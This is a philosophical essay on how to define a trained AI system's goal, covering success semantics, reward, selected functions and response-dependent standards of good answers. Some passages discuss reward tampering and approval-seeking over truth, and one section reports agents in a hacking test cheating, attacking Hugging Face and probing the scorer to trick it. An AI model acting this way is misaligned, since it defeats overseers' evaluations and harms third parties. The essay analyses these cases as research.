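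The wrong answer about the two medicines is like an imitation cherry. The rater can't tell it from a true answer, so training reinforces it just as it would a true one.

Whyte's solution was to count something as satisfying a desire only if it would still extinguish the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. This excludes imitation cherries, because the customer would stop going back for them if her perception were better. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the agent wants. Defining an improvement as any greater ability to tell things apart doesn't solve this problem. It would include the ability to tell cherries picked on a Tuesday from those picked on a Wednesday, which has no bearing on what the customer wants. A much finer sense of taste might also change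 her desires, so that she now wants only cherries of a certain acidity. To exclude irrelevant improvements and those that alter the desire, we have to know what the desire is for.

*Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), a thesis, proposes a repair that starts from "immediate desires", whose content doesn't depend on the content of the agent's other mental states. The desire for real cherries is not immediate, because it goes away when the customer believes she has eaten real cherries. A craving for a certain taste is a better candidate, because the taste itself ends the craving. An imitation that produces the taste really satisfies the craving, so the customer has made no mistake. On this account, immediate desires determine the content of the simplest beliefs, these beliefs determine the content of further desires, and so on.

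This is a recursion with a base case, and it seems to avoid Chandler's objection, provided that the content of a simple belief depends only on how it combines with immediate desires. Ann's wish about her dog then doesn't affect what she believes about the fridge. But if only taste matters at this level, and Ann can't taste the difference between chocolate and carob, then the belief that there is chocolate in the fridge is the same as the belief that there is carob in it. The difference matters to the dog, since carob is harmless. Only beliefs at a higher level could capture that difference, so most of the account still has to be worked out at that level.

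### Obstacles that nobody thought of

Even if we know what a person wants, her success may depend on things she has no beliefs about. Robert Brandom raised this objection to Whyte in 1994. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) gives the example of someone who wants cookies and correctly believes that they are in the kitchen cupboard. The cupboard is locked, so her action fails even though all the beliefs behind it were true.

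Whyte replied that people also act on the belief that nothing stands in their way, and that in this case the belief was false. Nanay objects that this further belief can be understood in two ways, and that neither works. If it is whatever a person must believe in order to act at all, it is too weak, because people often try things they think have only some chance of working. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the principle is uninformative about things like cookies and cupboards.

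Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel tried to supply the missing beliefs by calling them implicit. Someone who succeeds in drinking from a flask is entitled to conclude that it had no hole, even if she never thought about it. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) points out that this entitlement comes from succeeding, whereas the theory needs a false belief to explain why a drinker fails. Someone who has failed to drink has no such grounds for thinking that the flask had no hole.

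González de Prado Salas nevertheless thinks Nanay's charge of emptiness is too quick, because we can compare several actions that result from one belief. A cook who believes that the water in a pot is boiling may put fresh pasta in it or use it to calibrate a thermometer. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking, and enough salt would spoil only the calibration, so neither the freshness of the pasta nor the absence of salt is part of what the cook believes. But some obstacles, such as someone knocking over the pot a second later, would make both actions fail. The cook is disposed to base only a limited number of actions on the belief, and there may always be another obstacle that would ruin them all. We then can't tell whether she believes only that the water is boiling or also that nobody will knock over the pot.

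Nanay's own version is more modest. It covers only the states that directly guide a movement, such as a representation of an apple's size and position that guides the hand, and it replaces the guarantee of success with a higher probability. Leaving out a detail about actions that are parts of other actions, such a state represents a condition C if

P(success | C) > P(success | not C),

whatever else is going on in the agent's mind.

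Too many conditions pass this test. González de Prado Salas describes a frog that shoots its tongue at the spot where it represents a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is at that spot, but also if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, provided the frog is there too, or if the fly is slightly to the right, because the tongue sometimes drifts. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't help, because "the fly is at that spot and there is no gust of wind" raises it more than "the fly is at that spot". Shojaeenejad's repair uses Nanay's probabilities for beliefs in general, so it has the same problem.

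A company would get a similar result if it defined the answering system's goal as whatever most raises the probability of a high mark. A true answer may raise that probability, but a true answer and a cheerful, unhurried rater would probably raise it more, and nobody would say that the system's goal includes the rater's mood.

### Reward as the satisfying event

Reinforcement learning seems to provide what Whyte needed, since the reward visibly reinforces behaviour. Some philosophers define human desires through the brain's reward system, and Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies this approach to machines. Tan argues that a desire is best characterized by its relation to rewards and how rewards produce learning signals, and that this makes it much less strange to attribute desires to computer programs. If Tan is right, we might discover a system's goal by finding out what reinforced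 its behaviour.

When the answering system correctly explains how to reheat rice, the rater approves of the answer and types an 8, which becomes the reward. The system's goal might be that reward or something that usually causes it, such as a true answer or the rater's approval.

If we choose the reward as what satisfies the system's goal, the medicine answer satisfied it completely, since it earned a 9. An answer would also satisfy it if a rater meant to type 3 but typed 8, because training reinforces that answer like any other that gets an 8. The rater's approval therefore doesn't matter in itself. The number doesn't either, because a software fault that shifted the weights in the same direction without any number would make the answer just as probable in future. This argument ultimately makes the system's goal a change in its own weights, which is hardly what anyone means by its goal.

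If we choose the usual cause, we have to say which one. Suppose the raters know the subject of 900 of the 1,000 training questions, and give high marks to exactly those answers that they believe. Being believed then goes with high marks on all 1,000 questions, but truth does so only on the 900. On this reading, the system's goal is to be believed, and the medicine answer again fulfils it. The company may reply that true answers are the cause that matters, but the reason to prefer them is that the company wanted them, not anything in the reinforcement.

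The system also doesn't fit Whyte's definition, which requires a single event to both end the desire and reinforce the behaviour. Whatever drives the answering system to write its paragraph stops when the paragraph is finished, perhaps hours before a rater reads it. The rater's mark then reinforces the answer but doesn't end a desire. By Whyte's standard, the system therefore has no basic desires from which his construction could begin.

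If the goal were defined by reinforcement alone, without extinction, the same outcome could satisfy the system early in training and frustrate it later. Engineers often compare each mark with the average for recent answers, because this makes training steadier. A mark of 6 then reinforces an answer when the average is 5 and discourages it once the system has improved and the average is 7.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

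In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained system will probably not aim at its reward. The answering system, for example, never sees its marks, which only shift its weights. A high mark strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the answer. If the network produced the advice about rice by combining facts about bacteria, training strengthens this way of combining facts. It can't strengthen a plan to obtain high marks if the network had no such plan.

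Turner imagines people who train an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the system later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened ways of thinking about rubbish, not about buttons. It can also predict that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons, which wouldn't get rubbish into the bin. Similarly, someone may avoid heroin because they know that taking it would strongly reinforce taking it.

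In the same year, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would try to control their own reward. They consider an agent that learns to predict its reward and plans accordingly. Its experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the world and the hypothesis that reward depends on what a sensor reports. The agent therefore has a reason to test them, for example by interfering with the sensor, and to keep interfering if that increases its reward. The argument is plausible for programs designed to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't refute Turner's point about the answering system, because it assumes an agent that already plans for reward.

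Ajeya Cotra's argument, also from 2022, applies more directly to the answering system. Whenever raters make mistakes, a system that predicts what they will approve of earns higher marks than one that tells the truth. Training will therefore favour such predictions once the system starts making them. Turner's account allows for this, but it doesn't imply that the system will ever start making them, or that it would value the marks for their own sake.

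Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave a language model the aim of pleasing reward models, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

Turner and his critics disagree about a matter of fact. If a system's goal were defined as whatever reinforces it, Turner's claim would be false by definition, and nobody would need to run an experiment or look inside the system to refute it. Both sides evidently mean something else by "goal", roughly what the system's internal processes work towards when it chooses an output.

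The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty. Only the coin earned a reward, so a definition by reinforcement makes the coin the agent's goal, even though the agent often ran past it once the researchers had moved it. The coin was visible on the screen, and the only reason to suppose that the agent believed it was still at the end of the level is to reconcile the definition with the agent's behavior.

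### When nothing reinforces the system any more

Once training stops, outcomes no longer reinforce the answering system. If we take the definition literally, the system loses its goals after the last correction, even though it would still give the same answers to the same questions.

One could define the system's goal as whatever would reinforce it if training resumed, but the goal would then depend on who did the rating. If the company hired raters who like gloomy answers, the system's goal would change that day, before they had rated anything. Specifying the original raters and rules would avoid this problem. But then the goal is whatever those raters would mark highly, so by definition the system could not have acquired a goal different from its training signal.

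Something like satisfaction can still occur within a single conversation, because the system reads the earlier messages before it writes the next one. Suppose a user is anxious about her two medicines, and the system reassures her for as long as she writes that she is worried. When she writes that a particular phrase has calmed her, the system returns to plain information, and if her worry comes back, it uses that phrase again. Her calm has ended the reassurance and made the successful phrase more likely, so her calm plays the role that chocolate plays for Ann. Engineers could test this by varying the user's replies, without first assuming that the system wants to calm her.

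The problem of the imitation cherries arises here too. A user who is still frightened but types "thank you, I feel better" affects the system in the same way as one who really is calm, because the system has only her text. A defender of immediate desires could say that the system's goal is to receive messages of that kind. That may be true of some systems, but the company still wouldn't know whether the system would choose a frightening truth over a false reassurance if the user was never going to write back.

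Many users ask one question and leave, so nothing later in their conversations can reinforce or extinguish anything. The events that reinforced such answers all took place during training. Fred Dretske and David Papineau, in different ways, use past events of that kind to determine what a state is for.

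## Defining an objective by what training selected for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but people regard only pumping as the heart's function. Philosophers of biology usually explain the difference by history. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had young with similar hearts, and the noise made no difference to this. Pumping therefore explains why hearts exist today. A thing's selected function is the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it.

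In Larry Wright's simple 1973 version of the idea, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied an organ's function more closely to its ancestry, so an organ can have a function it fails to perform. A heart with a torn valve may hardly pump, but it exists because the hearts it descends from pumped, so pumping is its function and it is malfunctioning. The effect needn't even be common. In one of Millikan's examples, almost every sperm fails to reach an egg, but sperm exist because a few earlier ones succeeded.

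Defining the objective by what training selected for gives the answering system a standard it can fall short of, which its dispositions could not provide. The standard still applies after training ends, because what training selected for doesn't change when the corrections stop.

But Wright's version counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. On Wright's view, the leak's function is to poison people. Similarly, a software bug could persist because it crashes the program that would have found it. In 2018 Nicholas Shea proposed a list of processes that create functions, rather than a single formula. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*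 (2025) gives his list as natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an organism or system, and learning from feedback.

### A definition from the training history

Training is a case of learning from feedback, so the definition carries over. A mechanism M in a trained system has the function of producing an effect E if and only if

- during training, outputs that M helped to produce had the effect E; and
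- M is in the system now partly because those outputs had that effect.

The system's objective is then the effect for which training kept the mechanisms behind its outputs.

The two conditions don't contain the word "objective" or any substitute for it. They concern past outputs, the effects of those outputs, and past changes to the weights. The raters may have had their own ideas about what a good answer is, but the definition needs only the marks they gave and how those marks changed the weights. Engineers can test the causal claim by going back to a saved copy of the weights, changing the marks that depended on E, and seeing whether M still develops.

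Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, makes the same point about purposes in general. On his account, A's purpose is B if and only if A is present because some past process selected things that do B. He adds that readers who dislike this use of "purpose" can replace the word with talk of selection, so the definition passes the test of eliminability. It is also conservative, because it doesn't guarantee that a mechanism has any function. Some mechanisms may be left over from the random initial weights.

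Nanay argued that the biological theory is circular because it needs functions to sort organs into kinds. A diseased heart that can't pump gets its function from the history of hearts, but if it counts as a heart only because its function is to pump, the theory is circular. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg published a reply in 2012. A natural way to avoid the circularity is to group organs by descent, whatever they now do. This is even easier for a network, because engineers can identify a mechanism by its weights and trace those weights back through earlier copies. The circularity would return if they identified the mechanism as "the part that tries to tell the truth".

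*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection to teleosemantics, the theory that selected functions determine what mental states are about. It argues that the theory can't explain how representation first arises, because the theory already assumes a system that uses its states as representations. The paper doesn't object to the theory as an account of what the states of a working system represent. The objection is serious for anyone asking when in training the answering system first had an objective, but it doesn't make the two conditions circular.

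It is less obvious that training is really selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that it is, and takes the function of a network's weights to be their part in reducing the loss. But natural selection works on variants that have already lived and bred, whereas a training step computes the slope of the loss and changes all the weights before anyone has tried the new values. The effects of the new weights therefore can't explain how those weights arose, only why they stay much the same through thousands of later corrections. That is enough for the definition, which requires only an explanation of why the mechanism is still there. Butlin also considers the analogy imperfect but close enough.

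### Learned behaviour and desire

Dretske's account of learned behaviour fits trained systems well. Butlin explains it with the example of a bird whose visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state coincides with red pellets. If the state had coincided with gravel, pecking would have brought no food. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action, because the link between the state and the pellets helps to explain the pecking.

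Yet in 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, arguing that intelligence must come from learning and that nothing artificial does. This was odd even then, because he had discussed learning in artificial networks in his 1988 book. The engineers of the answering system wrote its training program, and training produced its weights.

On Papineau's view, a desire is for the effect that led evolution, or the person's own learning, to keep desires of that type. This appeal to selection gives success semantics the independent account it needed of what satisfies a desire.

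Papineau describes a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park and isn't sure why. It could be the flowers or the restful atmosphere, and everyday psychology may not settle which. But some effect of her earlier visits has kept the desire going, and Papineau says this effect is what she wants.

Papineau prefers this definition to the ones based on extinction and reinforcement. Eating salted peanuts makes people want more, so satisfying a desire doesn't always end it. It also doesn't always reinforce the means used to satisfy it. Papineau has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he still has no wish to visit the shop for its own sake.

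A harder case for Papineau is a belief that evolution favours even when it is false. People facing an unavoidable fight may be disposed to believe that they won't get hurt, because those who believe it don't flinch. Papineau calls preventing flinching a special purpose, which some beliefs have in addition to their normal purpose of helping to satisfy desires. A coward who believes he won't get hurt and joins the battle won't get what he wants most, which is to stay unhurt.

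Training could give the answering system something similar. If raters prefer confident answers, training will strengthen whatever makes the system answer confidently, whether or not its answers are right. The wrong answer about the two medicines could then come from a mechanism that makes the system overconfident, even if training kept its other mechanisms because they made its answers accurate.

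### When a function amounts to a goal

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin argues that supervised learning likewise gives a system only functions, but that reinforcement learning can give it goals.

Butlin's example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, it receives the correct label, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, since it learns to output "panda" partly because some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks this shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak, because AlexNet isn't trying to bring anything about.

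His contrasting example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games. It receives only the change in its score, and each move affects what appears on the screen next. To do well, it has to make moves that earn nothing immediately but lead to situations where it can earn more. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and after each action it shifts the estimate in the direction of

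R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a version of the answering system learned this way from conversations. It first asks the user which medicines she means, which earns no mark, and then answers, which earns an 8. Let γ be 0.9, let both estimates start at 0, and let each correction move an estimate half the distance. After the first conversation, the estimate for answering is 4 and the estimate for asking is 0. In the second conversation, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 for asking, so that estimate rises by half of this, to 1.8, and now reflects the mark that asking makes possible later.

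Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, a system has goals if its outputs come from learning that depends on how outputs affect later inputs, and that works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode. A system that has stopped learning still has goals, because its outputs still result from that history. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

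Some systems that learn from rewards don't have goals by Butlin's standard. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Whether the answering system qualifies depends on what we count as an output. It receives a question, writes a paragraph and gets a mark, and the next question doesn't depend on the paragraph. If we count only the whole paragraph, there is nothing later for the output to affect. But the system writes the paragraph one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. If we count each word as an output, training on the final mark can favour early words for what they allow later. A system trained on whole conversations would be a clearer case.

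Nor does Butlin's account specify the goal very closely. What his agents learn to increase is reward, whatever that reward was meant to measure.

### Flies, food and small dark things

A frog snaps its tongue at passing flies, and also at pellets from an air gun. Natural selection kept the mechanism because snapping at small, dark, moving things caught flies, and flies fed the frog. We could therefore say the mechanism is for catching small dark moving things, for catching flies, or for getting food. A frog that swallows a pellet has succeeded under the first description but made a mistake under the last. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories of content, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* attributes much of the suspicion that the project is doomed to it.

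The answering system has the same problem. The function of the mechanism behind its answers could be to produce true answers, to win a rater's approval or to get high scores. The medicine answer failed by the first standard and succeeded by the other two.

The most common reply, according to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), draws on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of. Suppose a toy lets only its smallest balls fall through its holes, and the smallest balls are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, not their colour. This distinction explains why hearts aren't for thumping. As Goode and Griffiths objected, it doesn't obviously help with the frog, whose success depended both on its target being small and dark and on that target being food. Likewise, the truth of an answer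 can affect the rater's approval, which can affect the score, so all three can make a difference to what training selects.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) proposes human feedback as a source of functions that concern the world, because raters apply norms such as truthfulness. This is more promising than the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model only predicts missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that predicting words gives a model any function directed at things in the world. But raters can only reward what seems true to them, so their feedback alone doesn't settle whether training selected for truth or for the raters' approval.

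### Three ways of choosing

The company could appeal to its own intentions and say that the training was for truth, because it hired raters to get true answers. Butlin gives this some support when he notes that ways of learning have functions, which come from evolution or from their designers. But if the designers' intention decides which effect counts, the company can't use the definition to find out whether the system has acquired a different goal. And if the company wanted the definition to explain what it intended, the explanation is circular.

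Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal. A frog's stomach gains nothing from a pellet, and signals from the eye have helped it only when food was there, so on her view they represent food. In the answering system's training, the program that corrects the weights uses the score and needs only a number. The rater uses the paragraph only to choose a mark. The user who will take the medicines needs a true answer, but she arrives after training and played no part in the selection.

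We could include users by considering a slower process, in which the company withdraws versions of the system that people stop using. But that process selects for whatever keeps users, and flattery may keep them as well as truth does. A user's needs are also harder to identify than a stomach's. Someone deciding whether to take two medicines needs the truth, while someone who has already taken them safely and can't sleep may need comfort. Millikan's approach therefore still relies on an objective, the user's. This becomes circular only if we use the system's purpose to determine what the user needs from its answer.

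The remaining proposal is to choose the most specific cause that explains why training kept the mechanism. This doesn't mention anyone's objective. If it favours the score because a 9 strengthens the mechanism whether or not the answer is true, a similar argument would show that hearts aren't for pumping. Once we know how many young an animal left, it makes no further difference to the next generation whether its heart pumped well. Every organ was kept for its contribution to reproduction, and the interesting question is what each one contributed. Papineau makes a related point about desires. Evolution favoured ours because they tended to spread our ancestors' genes, yet what we want is warmth, sex and chocolate. A high score in training corresponds to having many young. Every mechanism that training keeps has to raise the score somehow, so saying that one is for high scores doesn't distinguish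 it from the others.

Asking how each mechanism raised the score is more informative. Suppose one part of the network compares a draft answer with what the system has learned about the subject, and another estimates how convincing the draft will sound. Both parts help earn high marks when the raters know the subject, but only the second reliably does when they don't. Training may keep the first part because it makes answers accurate and the second because it makes them convincing. The system would then have no single objective, and the engineers could ask which part was responsible for the medicine answer.

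There is some evidence that networks contain mechanisms of this specific sort. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. A second program could read the contents of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Training rewarded predicting moves, and the model seems to have done this by keeping track of the board.

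Choosing the specific contribution is the best of the three proposals for finding an acquired goal, because it doesn't assume one. Some indeterminacy remains, since the function of the part that compares drafts with what the system has learned might be to make the drafts true or to make them agree with textbooks, and these differ only where the textbooks are wrong. The method also requires far more knowledge of the network than its outputs provide.

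### Retraining a credit scorer

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) invent a system called SmartCredit to show why training history matters. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because SmartCredit scored her 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her a diagram with ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. It then explains that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, adjusting its weights until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With other training data, the same starting network could have learned to judge people's political affiliation.

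Cappelen and Dever argue that facts outside such a system help to determine what its outputs mean. The training history connects the output of 550 with credit, but leaves unclear whether it represents creditworthiness or the assessors' judgement of it. Training kept the weights because they matched the assessors' scores, so where the assessors were prejudiced against a neighbourhood, the weights that best match their scores reproduce that prejudice.

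Retraining adds another difficulty. Suppose a bank uses a million corrections to train a network to detect borrowers who will default, and then another ten thousand to train it to detect borrowers whose defaults will be costly. If the network now flags someone who is likely to default on a tiny loan, the flag is correct by the standard of the first training but a mistake by the standard of the second.

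Biology has similar cases. Penguins descend from birds that used their wings to fly, but selection has long kept the wings for swimming, so it makes sense to give recent selection priority. By that rule, the network becomes a detector of costly defaults at some point during the second training, not when the bank's managers decide on the change or after a single correction. A part that recognizes missed payments may have served both purposes without changing. We can't expect a sharp boundary between the two objectives, and the definition doesn't need one. It does require the bank to keep records of both trainings, since it may not be possible to work out their order from the finished weights alone.

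### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, each on its own isolated system. They began using an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, read the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

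This is what one might expect if training had selected these agents for high scores rather than for solving the tasks behind the scores. An agent that cared only about finding real security flaws would have little use for the scorer. But a simple wish for a high score of one's own doesn't fit the fact that agents recruited "sacrificial" members, who deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. Learning about a scorer could also serve several different goals.

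The finding is even weaker evidence about selected functions, because it covers a week of behaviour rather than the training that the definition refers to. An interest in the scorer might have developed because it raised rewards in earlier training, or it might have come from texts about hacking or other agents' messages. Deciding between these explanations would require examining how rewards changed the model during training, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack.

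### Copies, mergers and Swampman

The definition still applies to a copied file of weights. The copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of what they did in training, so their functions pass to the copy as they do from parent to child.

The case is less clear for merged networks, which engineers sometimes make by averaging the weights of two trained networks. If a weight is 0.4 in one network and 0.8 in the other, it becomes 0.6, a value that neither training favoured. A mechanism that both networks shared may survive the averaging and keep its function. But if the merged network does something that neither parent did, no past selection explains that behaviour, so it has no function, even if it is useful. Engineers who make fifty such mergers and release the one with the best test results have added a small selection process.

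The extreme case is a system with no history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical replica of him. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) counts this "Swampman" among the most influential challenges to teleosemantics. Swampman would talk as Davidson did, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him, so the theory implies that his words and thoughts are about nothing. A faulty disk might also, by chance, come to hold exactly the answering system's weights. The resulting system would tell users that the two medicines are safe together, but by the same reasoning it would not be malfunctioning, because it would have no function.

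Butlin accepts the corresponding conclusion that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Papineau admits that most philosophers find the result about beliefs absurd. He replies that his theory is meant to identify what beliefs are, as chemists identified water with H₂O, rather than to capture what people ordinarily mean by "belief". A successful theory of that kind, he argues, may overrule a few intuitions about strange cases. Shea's theory makes the result less drastic. It doesn't require an evolutionary past, so Swampman could acquire functions as he began to learn.

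Nobody will ever have to deal with a disk like that, but machine learning routinely produces exact or nearly exact imitations. Butlin considers one system trained by reinforcement learning and a second trained by supervised learning to reproduce the first one's outputs. Developers often do much the same to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model. Butlin holds that the imitator isn't an agent, even if it behaves exactly like the original, because it was trained only to match the original's outputs, without regard to what its own outputs led to.

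Suppose the original answering system learned to reassure people and the imitator learned to copy its answers. When both say the medicines are safe, the original is reassuring someone and the imitator is matching the original. The definition separates two systems that no list of outputs could separate. This is an advantage if we want to know how each came to give its answer, but a disadvantage if we want to predict what the imitator will tell the next worried user, because we predict best by treating it as if it had the original's goal.

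## Defining good outputs as those people would approve

The history of the answering system's training may reveal the goal it acquired, but the company can't learn from that history what goal the system should have had. To define the intended objective, it has to say which outputs are good. One natural idea is to leave this to people whose judgment it trusts:

An output is good if and only if suitable judges would approve of it in suitable conditions.

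If the judges are pharmacists with time and a reference book, the answer about the two medicines is not good, even though a hurried rater gave it a 9. So the definition allows actual raters to be wrong. It also covers questions nobody has asked yet.

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if its definition refers to the judgments or other responses of suitable people in suitable conditions. Mark Johnston coined the term in 1989. In the standard example, red things are those that would look red to normal observers in normal light, so a tomato in a dark cellar is red and a white wall under a red lamp isn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Crispin Wright uses judgments instead of sensations because he thinks responses such as nausea or amusement are too crude for subjects like morality and meaning.

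### Approved because good, or good because approved?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. But Euthyphro thinks an action is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. The "if and only if" is true on both views, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose that the pharmacists would approve of exactly the good answers. For the two medicines, Socrates' explanation, that they would approve of the answers because the answers are good, is clearly right. Whether two drugs react in the body doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and if every pharmacist had wrongly learned that the drugs were safe together, patients who took both would still fall ill. Euthyphro's explanation, that answers are good because suitable people would approve of them, is more plausible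 for jokes, since an answer can hardly be funny if no suitable person would ever laugh at it.

If judges approve of answers because the answers are good, their approval is only a way of detecting good answers. The company can still use it for that, but it hasn't yet said what makes an answer good. If answers are good because judges approve of them, the definition does explain what "good" means, but it is unclear what the judges base their approval on.

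The comparison with colour is weakest here because nobody needs a reason to see a tomato as red, whereas a pharmacist who approves of an answer usually has one, such as its accuracy. In that case, the accuracy seems to make the answer good, and her approval adds nothing. If she has no reason, it is hard to see why the company should care about her approval. John McDowell, who compared values with colours in 1985, accepted that they differ in that a valuable thing merits approval and doesn't merely cause it. But "merits" is too close in meaning to "good" to help a company avoid a circular definition.

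A defender of the definition could reply that a good answer has to balance several qualities. The pharmacist considers accuracy, length, and the risk of frightening a patient into stopping a medicine she needs. Nobody can write down how much each should count, and perhaps the right balance is just the one sensible people would choose. Accuracy would still not depend on their approval. This seems the most defensible version for the answering system, because the judges can base their approval on qualities such as accuracy but still have to decide how to weigh them.

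### Which conditions are suitable

Johnston and Wright both reject defining suitable conditions as whatever conditions make the judges right, because they consider this trivial. Similarly, it is true that the millionth digit of pi is 7 if and only if mathematicians would judge it to be 7 in whatever conditions make them right about it, but this doesn't help anyone find the digit, and it doesn't make the digit depend on mathematicians. Like the two-sentence circle, such a definition fits almost any set of answers. Someone who believed that flattering answers were the good ones could say that judges are right only when they approve of flattery.

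Wright therefore requires a substantial description of the conditions, one that says what they are. He also requires that whether the conditions hold not depend on which things have the quality in question. He thinks shape fails this second requirement. To judge an object's shape, people have to look at it from several sides while its shape stays the same, and whether its shape stays the same is already a fact about its shape. A company would make the same mistake if it required judges whom no bad answer had ever misled.

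Another option is to fix a list of conditions for judging. The company could require that the judges have slept, have two hours and certain reference books, and don't know which system wrote the answer. Wright lists conditions for judging colour, such as a clear view, normal eyesight, and outdoor light, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Roderick Firth proposed a more ambitious list for ethics in 1952. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Lewis (1989) names Firth's view among the relatives of the dispositional theory of value, on which a thing's value depends on how people are disposed to respond to it.

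A list like the company's is not circular, because a clerk could check every item without knowing which answers are good. But it may be wrong. If the reference books share a misprint about the two medicines, rested pharmacists will approve of the wrong answer, and that answer will count as good under the definition. The company will want to say that it should have listed a better book, but it can't justify this by the definition, under which nothing went wrong. It could insist that it only ever wanted answers that pass this review, but few companies would say so after a user had fallen ill.

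Philip Pettit proposed a third approach in *A theory of normal and ideal conditions* (1999), which starts from how people deal with disagreement. If two people disagree about the colour of a coat, they usually assume that something has interfered with one of the judgments and look for it, rather than conclude that the coat is red for one and brown for the other. Perhaps one of them saw the coat under a yellow street lamp. Over time, people learn to discount judgments made under such lamps, because doing so removes many disagreements, including those between what the same person thinks at night and the next morning. Suitable conditions are those that contain nothing that would lead people to discount a judgment in this way. People need only a habit of calling certain things red and a habit of treating disagreement as a sign of interference, so they don't need a list of the conditions beforehand.

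Pharmacists could proceed in the same way. Two of them disagree about the medicines and discover that one was using a handbook printed before doctors reported the reaction. They agree to discount judgments based on old handbooks. Later they notice that colleagues often reverse decisions they made at the end of a night shift, so they discount those too. They could also discover the misprint, because someone who had seen a patient fall ill would disagree with the book.

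Pettit's account avoids both the triviality of "whatever makes them right" and the rigidity of the list. Its weak point is what counts as resolving a disagreement. Pharmacists could reach agreement by ignoring their most junior colleague, who may be right. But if a disagreement is resolved only when people reach the correct verdict, the definition is circular again. Pettit can answer that people who silence a colleague usually face the same disagreement again, when another colleague or a sick patient turns up. That is plausible for medicines, where new evidence keeps appearing, but less so for whether an answer was tactful.

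The practice may also fail to produce agreement. Pettit and Frank Jackson conceded in 2002 that observers may not converge on any property, even in conditions that are favourable on independent grounds. Some answers would then be neither good nor bad, like the outputs that never receive a verdict in Kripke's scheme. Because the favourable conditions emerge from an ongoing practice, a company that adopts Pettit's account can't list them all before training starts.

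### When the review changes the answer

Creating even well-chosen conditions may change the thing that the judge has to assess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but the chameleon turns green when someone turns on the light. It was red in the dark, although it would not have looked red in suitable conditions. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this type of mistake and found it in some versions of the ideal-observer theory.

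The answering system could also produce a chameleon. For example, it might end a paragraph with "No pharmacist has checked this answer." For almost every user, this is true and worth knowing. But if suitable conditions include a check by a pharmacist, the sentence would be false there, and a careful pharmacist would reject it.

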